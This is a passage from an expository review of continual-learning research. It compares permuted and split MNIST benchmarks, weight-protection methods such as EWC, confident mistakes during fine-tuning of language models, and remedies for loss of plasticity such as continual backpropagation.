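Split MNIST with a shared head meets all five requirements. On this test, EWC and VCL retained only the latest task, while generative replay retained nearly everything. Farquhar and Gal then relaxed the requirements one at a time. Every method scored well when they used separate heads, and also when they trained with a shared head but ignored the outputs for all other tasks during testing. The protected networks could apparently still tell a 0 from a 1 when those were the only possible answers.

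Weight protection still performed poorly when the networks cycled through the tasks five times, so the rule against retraining matters less for ranking methods. The rule still matters in practice, for instance to a hospital that has to delete old patient data. The ranking also stayed the same on Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing images. Farquhar and Gal conclude that researchers should fix the design of their tests before moving to more complex images.

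### Confident and unsure mistakes

The argument rests on the error signal at the output units, pₖ − yₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability of digit k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the rest. Here are two possible predictions for a 7 from a new task:

| Output unit | Confident prediction | Error signal | Uniform prediction | Error signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.991 | +0.991 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
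| 7 (correct) | 0.001 | −0.999 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Each of the other eight | 0.001 | +0.001 | 0.1 | +0.1 |

The confident mistake produces a strong downward push on the unit for 3, which the old task still uses. The uniform prediction produces only a weak downward push on the units for each of the nine wrong digits. The unit for 7 gets nearly the same push in both cases. As a vector of ten numbers, the error signal has length 1.41 for the confident mistake and 0.95 for the uniform prediction, so for a single image, the uniform prediction's signal is only about a third smaller.

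The two cases differ more in how long the error signals stay large. A network converts its score for each digit into a probability, and the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores. Before the confident network assigns 7 the same probability as 3, it has to close a score gap of ln 991, or about 6.9, and its error signals stay large for most of the way. The unsure network starts with no gap, so its errors shrink from the first step.

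This matters for weight protection because the penalty is weakest at the start. EWC pulls weight i back with a strength of λFᵢ(wᵢ − w*ᵢ), which is zero when the new task begins and grows as the weight moves away. If λFᵢ is 1, a steady push of 0.99 moves the weight 0.99 from its old value before the two balance, while a push of 0.1 moves it only 0.1. Real pushes fade as the errors shrink, but confident mistakes make them last longer. By the time the penalty balances the push, the weights may have moved so far that the Fisher information, which EWC computed at their old values, no longer describes which weights matter for the old task.

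### The first batches of a new task

To check that permuted tasks cause less confident mistakes, Farquhar and Gal trained networks on one task for 120 passes and then on 15 small batches from a second. In the split version, the networks learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9. In the permuted version, they learned ordinary MNIST and then one permutation. Farquhar and Gal used VCL in both versions and averaged the gradient measurements over 100 runs.

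Entropy, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, measures the uncertainty of a prediction. It is 0 for a fully confident prediction and 2.30 for a uniform one over ten digits. Early in the second task, the average entropy was 0.003 on split digits and 0.453 on permuted ones. The new task's gradients in the final layer were also much larger on split digits, both in absolute terms and relative to the penalty's gradients. Farquhar and Gal focused on the final layer because early in training its gradients are several orders of magnitude larger than those of the early layers.

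The networks were less sure about permuted digits, but their predictions were far from uniform. Assuming natural logarithms, a network has an entropy of about 0.453 when it gives one digit a probability of 92% and spreads the rest evenly, though the average could also come from a mixture of very sure and very unsure predictions. Either way, a wrong answer at 92% produces nearly as large an error signal as one at 99%, so the formula for a single image probably can't explain the whole gap in gradients.

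The labels may partly explain why permuted tasks are easy. A gradient step averages over a batch of images, and in a permuted task that batch contains all ten digits. If the predictions are uniform, each output unit gets an error of +0.1 from the nine tenths of images that show other digits and −0.9 from the tenth that show its own, which averages to zero. Confident mistakes also average out at each unit if the network gives each answer about as often as that digit occurs.

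In the split version, every correct answer is between 5 and 9, but the network answers only 0 to 4. If it spreads its answers evenly, the average error signal is +0.2 for each old unit and −0.2 for each new one. The bias gradients equal these averages. For the weights, each signal is multiplied by an activation before averaging, but much of the effect should remain. So the split network would have large gradients in its final layer even if a 7 looked nothing like a 1, because the old labels have disappeared.

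The comparison therefore changes both how much the images resemble the old ones and which labels occur. A cleaner comparison would keep all ten digits in both tasks and rotate the images slightly, so that they still resemble the old ones.

Farquhar and Gal also tested the simplest form of their argument, that confident mistakes overpower the penalty. If that were the whole explanation, a stronger penalty should help. They multiplied VCL's penalty by 10, 100 and 1,000 on split MNIST with a shared head, and tried strengthening it only for the first few passes. None of these changes improved the results significantly. They concluded that the penalty probably pulls in the wrong direction as well as too weakly.

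This agrees with van de Ven and colleagues' point that protecting old distinctions does not teach a network to tell apart digits from different tasks. Confident mistakes plausibly explain why forgetting starts so quickly on split digits, but not why much stronger protection fails to stop it.

### Two permutations and twenty

Pfülb and Gepperth (2019) included permuted tasks in *A comprehensive, application-oriented study of catastrophic forgetting in DNNs* because they suspected these were much easier than other tests. From each of nine image datasets with ten classes, they made one pair of permuted tasks, eight pairs that split the classes five and five, and three pairs that added a single class to the other nine.

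They chose the network's size and initial learning rate using only the first task, since in practice nobody has the later data in advance. The table gives some of their results, as the percentage of test images from both tasks that the network classified correctly at the end of training. For the divided classes, it shows the worst result among the pairs of that type:

| Dataset | Network | Permuted pair | Five classes, then five | Nine classes, then one |
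|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Plain | 99 | 48 | 10 |
| MNIST | EWC | 98 | 31 | 71 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Plain | 88 | 45 | 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | EWC | 95 | 47 | 50 |
| Devanagari letters | Plain | 98 | 42 | 10 |
| Devanagari letters | EWC | 96 | 23 | 9 |

A network that learns the second task perfectly and forgets the first completely would score about 50% with five new classes and 10% with one. The plain network came close to both figures on MNIST, but on the permuted pair it did as well as a network trained on both permutations together. EWC helped when MNIST gained one new digit, but with five new digits it scored below the roughly 50% expected from complete forgetting.

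Pfülb and Gepperth concluded that the permuted pair caused no catastrophic forgetting for any method or dataset. Their own results include an apparent exception, a network with LWTA units that reached 98% on permuted photographs of fruit but ended at 12%. The comparison also slightly favours the permuted tasks, because each dataset had only one permuted pair and so no worst case to choose, but that can hardly explain a gap of 51 points on MNIST.

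Incremental moment matching, a method that works on the weights, did better, scoring 84% on the hardest division of MNIST into two tasks of five digits each. It trains a second copy of the network on the new task and then merges the two sets of weights. However, Pfülb and Gepperth had to use data from the first task to decide how much of each network to keep, which their rules for realistic use did not allow.

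Pfülb and Gepperth's finding of no forgetting on the permuted pairs depends on how they trained the networks. They never set the learning rate higher for the second task than for the first, and they reported the best result among the rates they tried. Kirkpatrick and colleagues, using different settings, saw a plain network start to forget the first permutation as soon as it began training on the second. Pfülb and Gepperth acknowledged that they had tested only two tasks and did not know what would happen with longer sequences.

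Longer sequences are harder even for EWC. In *Few-Shot Self Reminder to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting*, Wen, Cao and Huang (2018) trained networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units on twenty permutations. EWC did reasonably well for the first five tasks and then deteriorated severely. One likely reason is that the weights can move a little with each new permutation, so after many tasks the network may be far from the point where EWC measured the Fisher information for the early tasks.

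Wen and colleagues proposed storing a few old images along with the scores the network gave them, and penalising changes to those scores. With ten stored images per digit from each task, this beat EWC while using a fifth of the memory. The weights can move any distance as long as the outputs for the stored images stay the same.

Another experiment in the same paper counts against the idea that unfamiliar images make a test easy. For each task, Wen and colleagues passed every MNIST image through a four-layer network with new, fixed random weights. The transformation is reversible, so the images lose no information. EWC failed badly on these tasks, even though the images should look as unfamiliar as permuted digits.

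Permuted tasks must therefore have some other advantage. A new permutation may require changes only to the first layer, whereas undoing a nonlinear transformation takes more than rearranging that layer's weights. Permuted digits may also overlap less with each other than the transformed images do, since most pixels in a digit are black. Measuring the networks' confidence and the overlap of their inputs at the start of each transformed task would help decide between these explanations.

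### The case for keeping the test

Goldfarb and colleagues cite both critiques but still use permuted tasks. The tasks have an exact mathematical relationship to one another and are equally hard for a fully connected network. The theorem about similarity and forgetting depends on that exact relationship, and nobody can write down the transformation that turns photographs of dogs into photographs of trucks. A theory of forgetting has to start with tasks simple enough to analyse, and realism matters less at that stage.

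Permuted tasks are also a useful minimum standard for weight protection. If a penalty can't prevent forgetting across ten permutations, where conditions favour it, there is little reason to expect it to work on tasks that cause confident mistakes. This reasoning doesn't apply to every method, since the same test would have ruled out LwF despite its better results on split digits and photographs.

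Farquhar and Gal recommend split MNIST with a shared head as the basic test instead. They also write that peer review made authors feel they had to evaluate new methods on the same incomplete tests as older papers. This is direct testimony that habit helped keep permuted MNIST in use, though it comes from critics of the test.

### Confident mistakes in language models

Researchers now often take a model pretrained on a very large dataset and fine-tune it on a smaller one. This works because the model can reuse features from pretraining on the new task. Permuting the inputs would make most of those features useless. An edge detector works only if neighbouring pixels stay together, and a language model's knowledge of grammar would help little if someone replaced every word with another chosen at random. Permuted tasks therefore remove the main benefit of pretraining, and this also removes many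 of the situations in which a model would make confident mistakes.

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, looked for such mistakes in language models, which predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A "confident conflict" occurs when the model is almost certain of one token but the training text contains another. For example, the model may expect "ball" where the text has "truncated icosahedron".

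Diao and colleagues first tried ignoring tokens in the lowest 15% for both entropy and probability, which nearly eliminated the loss of general abilities. They then developed a gentler method that multiplies each token's loss by the entropy of the model's prediction, scaled to between 0 and 1. If the two predictions for the digit 7 were for tokens instead, the uniform one would have a weight of about 0.77 and the confident one about 0.02.

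They fine-tuned three models on 19,000 answers to maths problems, written by a larger model. The table shows average scores on three maths tests and three general tests:

| Model | Maths: before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Weighted by entropy | General: before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Weighted by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 68.3 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 81.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 |
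| GLM4, 9 billion | 34.5 | 40.1 | 39.4 | 76.6 | 70.6 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 43.8 | 66.5 | 65.5 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 83.7 |

The largest model provides the best evidence. It gained more than 20 points in maths with either method, so the weighted method didn't preserve general abilities just by learning less. The smallest model hardly improved at maths, so its results are less informative. GLM4 still lost almost four points on the general tests with the weighted method, so confident conflicts were probably not the only cause of forgetting, or the weighting did not suppress them enough.

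Confident conflicts can also contain things the model needs to learn. When Diao and colleagues discarded the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, the smallest model's maths score fell to 65.6, below its score before any fine-tuning. The gentler method protects the model's confident errors along with its knowledge, so it would be a poor choice for correcting outdated facts.

These results support Farquhar and Gal's mechanism in models far larger than those they tested. Researchers who relied on permuted digits would have been less likely to discover this mechanism, because permuting the pixels makes confident conflicts rarer.

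### Labels missing from the new data

Another cause of forgetting in language models could not appear in permuted tasks. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, studied a model trained mostly on English and code as it continued training on Korean text. The final layer of a language model has a row of weights for each token, called its output embedding. Many English tokens never occur in the Korean text, so no training example pushes their probability up.

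For a missing token, yₖ is always 0, so the error signal is pₖ, which is tiny but always pushes the token's probability down. Adam greatly amplifies this push because it divides each weight's average gradient by a running measure of the gradient's size, plus a small constant ε. A tiny gradient that always points the same way therefore moves a weight almost as far as a large one. If the gradient's typical size is 5 × 10⁻⁸ and ε has its default value of 10⁻⁸, the weight moves 83% of a full step. With ε at 10⁻⁴, it moves 0.05% of a full step.

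Han and colleagues tested this by freezing parts of the models during training. Freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five models without impairing their learning of Korean. Freezing the corresponding weights in the input layer had almost no effect. In seven of eight models, raising ε for the output layer alone removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting. (The smallest model was unstable at its usual learning rate.) The benefit varied across runs, and for one model, two of six runs recovered little and learned less Korean.

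Forgetting also varied with the new text. For a model with 410 million weights, Han and colleagues calculated how often the correct token in the old kinds of text was rare or absent in the new data. When the new data was mathematical text, this share was 34% and the loss on old text rose by 0.04; for code, the values were 56% and 0.08; for Korean, they were 63% and 0.66. The order was the same in two other models. The learning rates differed between these runs, so the increases are not strictly comparable.

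In permuted MNIST, all ten digits occur in every task, so every output keeps getting positive examples. In split MNIST with a shared head, the units for 0 and 1 are never correct again after the first task. Split MNIST is the better model for a switch from English to Korean, while permuted tasks are closer to fine-tuning on more text of a familiar kind. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned two models on English instructions, freezing the output embeddings removed less than 3% of the forgetting. Freezing some of the internal layers removed 28% and 40%, but also reduced learning somewhat.

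The effect of Adam also qualifies the argument about gradient size, because small gradients can still cause forgetting if the optimiser enlarges them and no penalty opposes them. Farquhar and Gal used Adam too, so the absolute size of the gradients in their experiment probably mattered less than the ratio between the new task's gradient and the penalty's.

Researchers still use weight protection when they fine-tune language models. *How to Alleviate Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs Finetuning?* (2025) measures how important each weight is on general text, penalises changes to the important ones, and reports better results than earlier methods. Han and colleagues left out EWC because it needs the original data to estimate importance, but they tried a uniform penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights. This penalty reduced forgetting only by making the model learn less Korean. Hsu and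 colleagues had found that a uniform penalty matched EWC on ten permuted tasks, so it would have looked like a much better choice on permuted digits.

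## Long permutation sequences and the loss of the ability to learn

A network that forgets nothing can still become worse at learning new tasks, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In the table of accuracies after each task, forgetting appears as a decline down a column, and loss of plasticity as a decline along the diagonal. If the accuracies along the diagonal are 97%, 95% and 90%, the network is learning each task less well than the one before.

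Psychologists came across this failure too. In 2000, Ellis and Lambon Ralph trained a network on one set of examples, then added more and continued training. The error stayed higher for the later examples than for the original ones, even after the same amount of practice. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, treat this as early evidence of lost plasticity, though in networks that were shallow by today's standards.

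### Equal difficulty and a falling diagonal

Permuted tasks are equally hard for a fully connected network with fresh weights, so a falling diagonal does not mean that the tasks are getting harder. If a network does worse than a fresh one on its hundredth permutation, the cause must be its earlier training.

In *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Elsayed and Mahmood (2024) used the Adam optimiser to compare a network restarted at each new permutation with one that kept its weights. The restarted network's accuracy stayed level along the sequence, while the other network's accuracy declined and ended up well below it.

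Another advantage of permuted-input tasks is that they can all share ten output units. In a 2018 study by Chaudhry and colleagues, networks received a new output head for each task and seemed to lose plasticity over ten tasks. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers removed the old heads, so the old heads had been interfering with the new task.

### Eight hundred permutations, one pass each

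In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) used a version called Online Permuted MNIST. Under each permutation, the network trains on each of the 60,000 training images once, in random order, with a gradient step after every image. The permutation then changes without any signal to the network. The full sequence has 800 permutations, or 48 million steps, and the network has three hidden layers of 2,000 units.

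The score for a task is the share of its 60,000 images that the network classifies correctly as they arrive. No separate test set is needed, because the network classifies each image before training on it in that arrangement. The score also depends on how quickly the network learns. A network that guesses at random for the first 3,000 images and then gets 95% right scores about 91%. If it guesses at random for the first 12,000 instead, it scores 78%. A lower score can therefore mean slower learning, lower final accuracy, or both.

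Accuracy rose over the first tasks and then fell steadily over the rest. At first, a trained network therefore seems to be a better starting point than an untrained one, but this advantage gradually disappears. Tests of forgetting usually use ten permutations, so they may end before the decline begins.

The decline occurred at several step sizes (learning rates) and in networks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units per layer, which were trained on 150 tasks. The smallest networks lost the most plasticity, but even the largest lost some. The decline also occurred whether the permutation changed every 10,000, 100,000 or 1 million images. *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) repeated the test with the same size of network and found a consistent fall in accuracy on test images.

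The effect was larger with photographs. Dohare and colleagues trained a convolutional network to distinguish one pair of ImageNet classes after another, such as cats from houses. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a linear network achieves. The pairs varied in difficulty, but their order was random, so later pairs were no harder on average.

### What changes inside the network

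The learning rule is the same for the first task and the eight-hundredth, so the cause must be in the weights. Dohare and colleagues measured three changes that accompanied the decline.

At a step size of 0.01, up to 25% of the rectifier units were dead after 800 permutations, meaning that they output zero for every image. A dead unit passes back no gradient, so its incoming weights stop changing. A new permutation could still revive a dead unit in the first layer by placing bright pixels on its few positive weights, unless its bias is too negative for any image to overcome. Dohare and colleagues write that such a unit never recovers because all the pixel values are positive, which is a little too strong.

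The weights also grew. Large weights can make the loss much steeper in some directions than in others. Gradient descent then needs small steps to avoid overshooting in the steep directions, which makes progress slow in the shallow ones.

Finally, the hidden units became more redundant. To measure this, the researchers listed a layer's activations for 2,000 images as a matrix and computed its singular values, which tell how much the activations vary in each independent direction. If pₖ is the k-th singular value's share of their sum, the effective rank is

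exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ).

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one value makes up 97% of their sum and the other three make up 1% each, the effective rank is only about 1.2, although there are still four directions. On permuted digits, the effective rank fell over successive tasks, which left the network with fewer distinct features at the start of each new task.

Several standard techniques made the decline worse. Networks trained with Adam lost plasticity drastically, with about 60% of their units dead and an early collapse in effective rank. Dropout, which Goodfellow and colleagues had recommended for reducing forgetting, also increased the loss of plasticity, yet networks trained with and without it scored similarly on all three measures. The three changes therefore can't fully explain the loss, and measuring them together does not show which of them slows learning.

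*SingularClip* tests a related cause by manipulating it. When an error signal passes backwards through a layer, the layer's weight matrix scales it by a different singular value in each direction. If one singular value is 2 and another is 0.01, a signal in the second direction reaches the earlier layers 200 times weaker than an equal signal in the first. This does little harm while the task stays the same, because training has enlarged the singular values in the directions that the task uses, but a new task may need other directions. The researchers trained networks on ordinary MNIST, starting with some singular values at 1 and the rest close to zero. Networks with fewer large values needed more steps to fit their training images. This experiment is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, although it used artificial starting weights rather than weights produced by training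 on a long sequence of tasks.

Their remedy is to clip the singular values of every layer to between ½ and 2 at the end of each task. Over 100 permutations of 10,000 MNIST images, this gave higher accuracy than six alternatives, including a full reset. However, it requires knowing how long the tasks are, and the network in the online test is not given that information. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) takes a similar approach, which keeps each layer from stretching signals much more in some directions than in others, and reports that this preserves plasticity on permuted digits and permuted CIFAR-10 photographs.

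### Resetting the least useful units

A fresh network has small, varied weights and few dead units. Continual backpropagation, the method that Dohare and colleagues propose, keeps restoring these properties by giving a few units new random weights as training goes on. It tracks the usefulness u of each hidden unit with a running average:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|,

where h is the unit's output for the current image and the sum runs over its outgoing weights. A unit scores low if it is nearly silent or if the next layer hardly uses it. From time to time the algorithm takes the unit with the lowest score in each layer, draws new random incoming weights for it and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The zeros ensure that the new unit doesn't disturb the network's answers, but they also give it a score of zero, so the algorithm protects it from another reset for a fixed number of steps.

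With continual backpropagation, resetting very few units was enough to keep accuracy from declining over the 800 permutations. At a replacement rate of one in a million per step, a layer of 2,000 units replaces one unit every 500 images, or 120 during each permutation. The network had almost no dead units, its weights stopped growing, and its effective rank stayed high. It also did better than a network restarted for every permutation, so it was still benefiting from earlier tasks.

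Two older methods also helped. L2 regularisation slowed the decline, but units kept dying. Here it means a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero, whereas the uniform penalty in the tests of EWC pulled weights towards their old values. Shrink and Perturb, which shrinks every weight and adds a little random noise to it, almost eliminated the decline, but only within a narrow range of noise levels.

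*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) counts a method as successful only if it beats a full reset of the network. Continual backpropagation succeeded on permuted digits and on pairs of ImageNet classes, but failed on a sequence made from CIFAR-100. L2 regularisation combined with layer normalisation, which rescales the activations within a layer, did well on other tests but failed on permuted digits. The rankings of methods for preserving plasticity therefore depend on the test, as do the rankings of methods for preventing forgetting.

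### New inputs and new labels

Other tests of plasticity keep the images and change the labels. In some, whole classes swap names, so that every 7 becomes a 2 and every 2 becomes a 5. The network can solve the new task exactly by swapping the weights of its output units and changing nothing else. In others, each image receives its own random label. *SingularClip* does this with 2,048 MNIST images and describes the new task as solvable by permuting the final layer. That works for swapped class names, but with random labels, two images that shared a label may now need different ones. Retraining the final layer is then enough only if the last hidden layer represents the images distinctly enough to separate them however they are grouped.

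A new permutation of the pixels, by contrast, requires the first layer to change. The layers above could in principle stay as they are, but nothing steers gradient descent toward that solution, and those layers initially receive scrambled inputs.

Elsayed and Mahmood used this difference to separate the two failures. Their networks received one million images, one at a time, with no signal when the task changed. On MNIST, the pixel order changed every 5,000 images, giving 200 permutations. On CIFAR-10, the class labels were permuted every 2,500 images, giving 400 tasks for which the old features remained useful.

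Versions of EWC and related methods adapted to this setting kept improving on the relabelled photographs, while AdamW, a variant of Adam with no protection against forgetting, never got far above 40%. The order reversed on the permuted digits, where the adapted EWC lost accuracy with successive permutations and Shrink and Perturb held steady. Protecting old weights helps when the next task can use them, but a new permutation makes most first-layer weights useless.

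The result leaves open whether weight protection itself destroys plasticity. Elsayed and Mahmood chose each method's settings for the highest accuracy on arriving images, so their search could have selected a weak penalty. The adapted EWC may have declined because it does nothing to revive dead units or shrink large weights.

### Networks that grow

If units die, a network could also add new ones. In *Plasticity of Growing and Elastic Neural Networks in Online Continual Learning*, Kong and Sutton (2026) start with a network that has no hidden units and add one, two or three during each permutation of 10,000 images. Each new unit receives the pixels and the outputs of all earlier hidden units. For comparison, a fixed network with three hidden layers of 200 units peaked early and then lost accuracy.

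Accuracy depended on whether the older units could still learn. When Kong and Sutton froze each unit's incoming weights as the next one arrived, accuracy declined because the network accumulated features for permutations that would never return. Accuracy remained high when all the weights stayed adjustable, even though the share of dead units kept rising. So a rising share of dead units isn't harmful in itself, as long as enough live ones remain.

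The drawback is that the network never stops growing. In an "elastic" version, Kong and Sutton started each task by removing any unit that gave no output on a random 5% of the task's images. Accuracy stayed high, and the network settled at a size roughly proportional to the number of units added per task. At that size, a network that gains one unit per task must also lose about one per task. This resembles continual backpropagation, except that the network's size isn't fixed in advance.

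Permuted digits may be an easy case for growth. *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity* found that units added to a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100 responded to images about as strongly as older units but received much weaker gradients, so they were slow to become useful. Adding units more often made this worse. In small fully connected networks, however, growth worked about as well as pruning a large network. Adding only one unit per 10,000 digits also gives each new unit plenty of time to learn.

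### Whether plastic networks also remember

Most of these studies cannot say whether preserving plasticity reduces forgetting, because they never return to an old permutation:

| Study | Permuted MNIST sequence | Accuracy measured on | Retests old permutations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dohare and colleagues | 800 tasks, 60,000 images each | Images as they arrive | No |
| Elsayed and Mahmood | 200 tasks, 5,000 images each | Images as they arrive | No |
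| *SingularClip* | 100 tasks, 10,000 images each | Training images of the current task | No |
| Kong and Sutton | 10,000 or 40,000 images per task | Images as they arrive | No |
| *The geometry of forgetting and plasticity in continual learning* | 30 tasks, up to 10 passes each | Test images | Yes |

Elsayed and Mahmood measure what they call forgetting as the fall in accuracy on arriving images between the start and end of the sequence. They note that this measure assumes the features from one task stay relevant to the next, which they say is untrue of permuted inputs. For those tasks, it measures much the same decline that other researchers call loss of plasticity.

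Continual backpropagation has no mechanism for remembering, as Dohare and colleagues acknowledge, because it scores units only on current data. The running average of each unit's score keeps 99% of its value at each step, so after 500 images of a new permutation, less than 1% of the earlier score is left. A unit that was important for an old permutation but is nearly silent on the current one is therefore a strong candidate for a reset. L2 regularisation and Shrink and Perturb also erode old solutions, because they shrink every weight that the current task does not maintain. Dohare and colleagues suggest a longer-term measure of usefulness to protect old tasks.

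*The geometry of forgetting and plasticity in continual learning* is the exception in the table. After thirty permutations, the researchers tested the networks on every earlier task. EWC retained the early tasks better than plain training, L2 regularisation or continual backpropagation. This is the clearest evidence on permuted tasks that a method for preserving plasticity cannot replace one that protects memory.

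The same study examined activations in the last hidden layer. With EWC, the activations for images of the same digit became more scattered relative to the distance between digits, eventually more so than in a network trained on all thirty tasks together. With L2 regularisation and continual backpropagation, the output weights stayed better aligned with the average activations for each digit. The study treats these effects as costs or benefits of the methods, but neither corresponds closely to forgetting. EWC had the most scattered activations but forgot the least, and the jointly trained network had poorer alignment than either L2 or continual backpropagation.

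The study is less informative about plasticity because training on a task stopped once accuracy reached a preset threshold, or after ten passes. A network that had become slower to learn could take more passes and still reach the same accuracy, which would hide the kind of decline that the online test exposes.

Elsayed and Mahmood designed a method to address both failures, utility-based perturbed gradient descent. For each weight, it estimates how much the loss would rise if the weight were zero, and scales this to a number U between 0 and 1. The update is

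w ← w − α(g + ξ)(1 − U),

where α is the step size, g is the gradient and ξ is random noise. A weight with U = 1 stays fixed, while one with U = 0 receives the full gradient step and the full noise. Combined with a pull towards zero, this method held its accuracy on permuted digits and kept improving on the relabelled photographs. It is a promising combination, but the evidence that it remembers is indirect, since it comes from faster learning of new labels.

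There is also a case for not retaining earlier tasks. *To Retain or to Adapt?* compares two extremes. One network restarts for each task and trains only on current data, while the other trains on a mixture of all the tasks so far. Both process the same number of examples per step and are judged on their average error on the current task. If the tasks are equally long, when the second network reaches the tenth task, only a tenth of its training examples come from that task.

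The mixed network may make fewer mistakes early in each task, but if the tasks conflict, the old data can also leave it with a higher final error. Suppose the head start saves 300 mistakes in total and the old data later cause one extra mistake per 100 images. Keeping the old data then reduces total mistakes on tasks of up to about 30,000 images and increases them on longer ones. The paper derives such a critical task duration mathematically and reports that experiments on image classification and reinforcement learning agree with its predictions. Its image tests include permuted CIFAR-10.

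On the online permuted test, old permutations never return, so remembering them is useful only if it helps the network learn the next one. A network can score high even if it forgets the old permutations completely. *To Retain or to Adapt?* limits its argument to cases where old knowledge matters only for current performance. Where it matters for other reasons, the paper still recommends training on all the tasks together as the standard to aim for.
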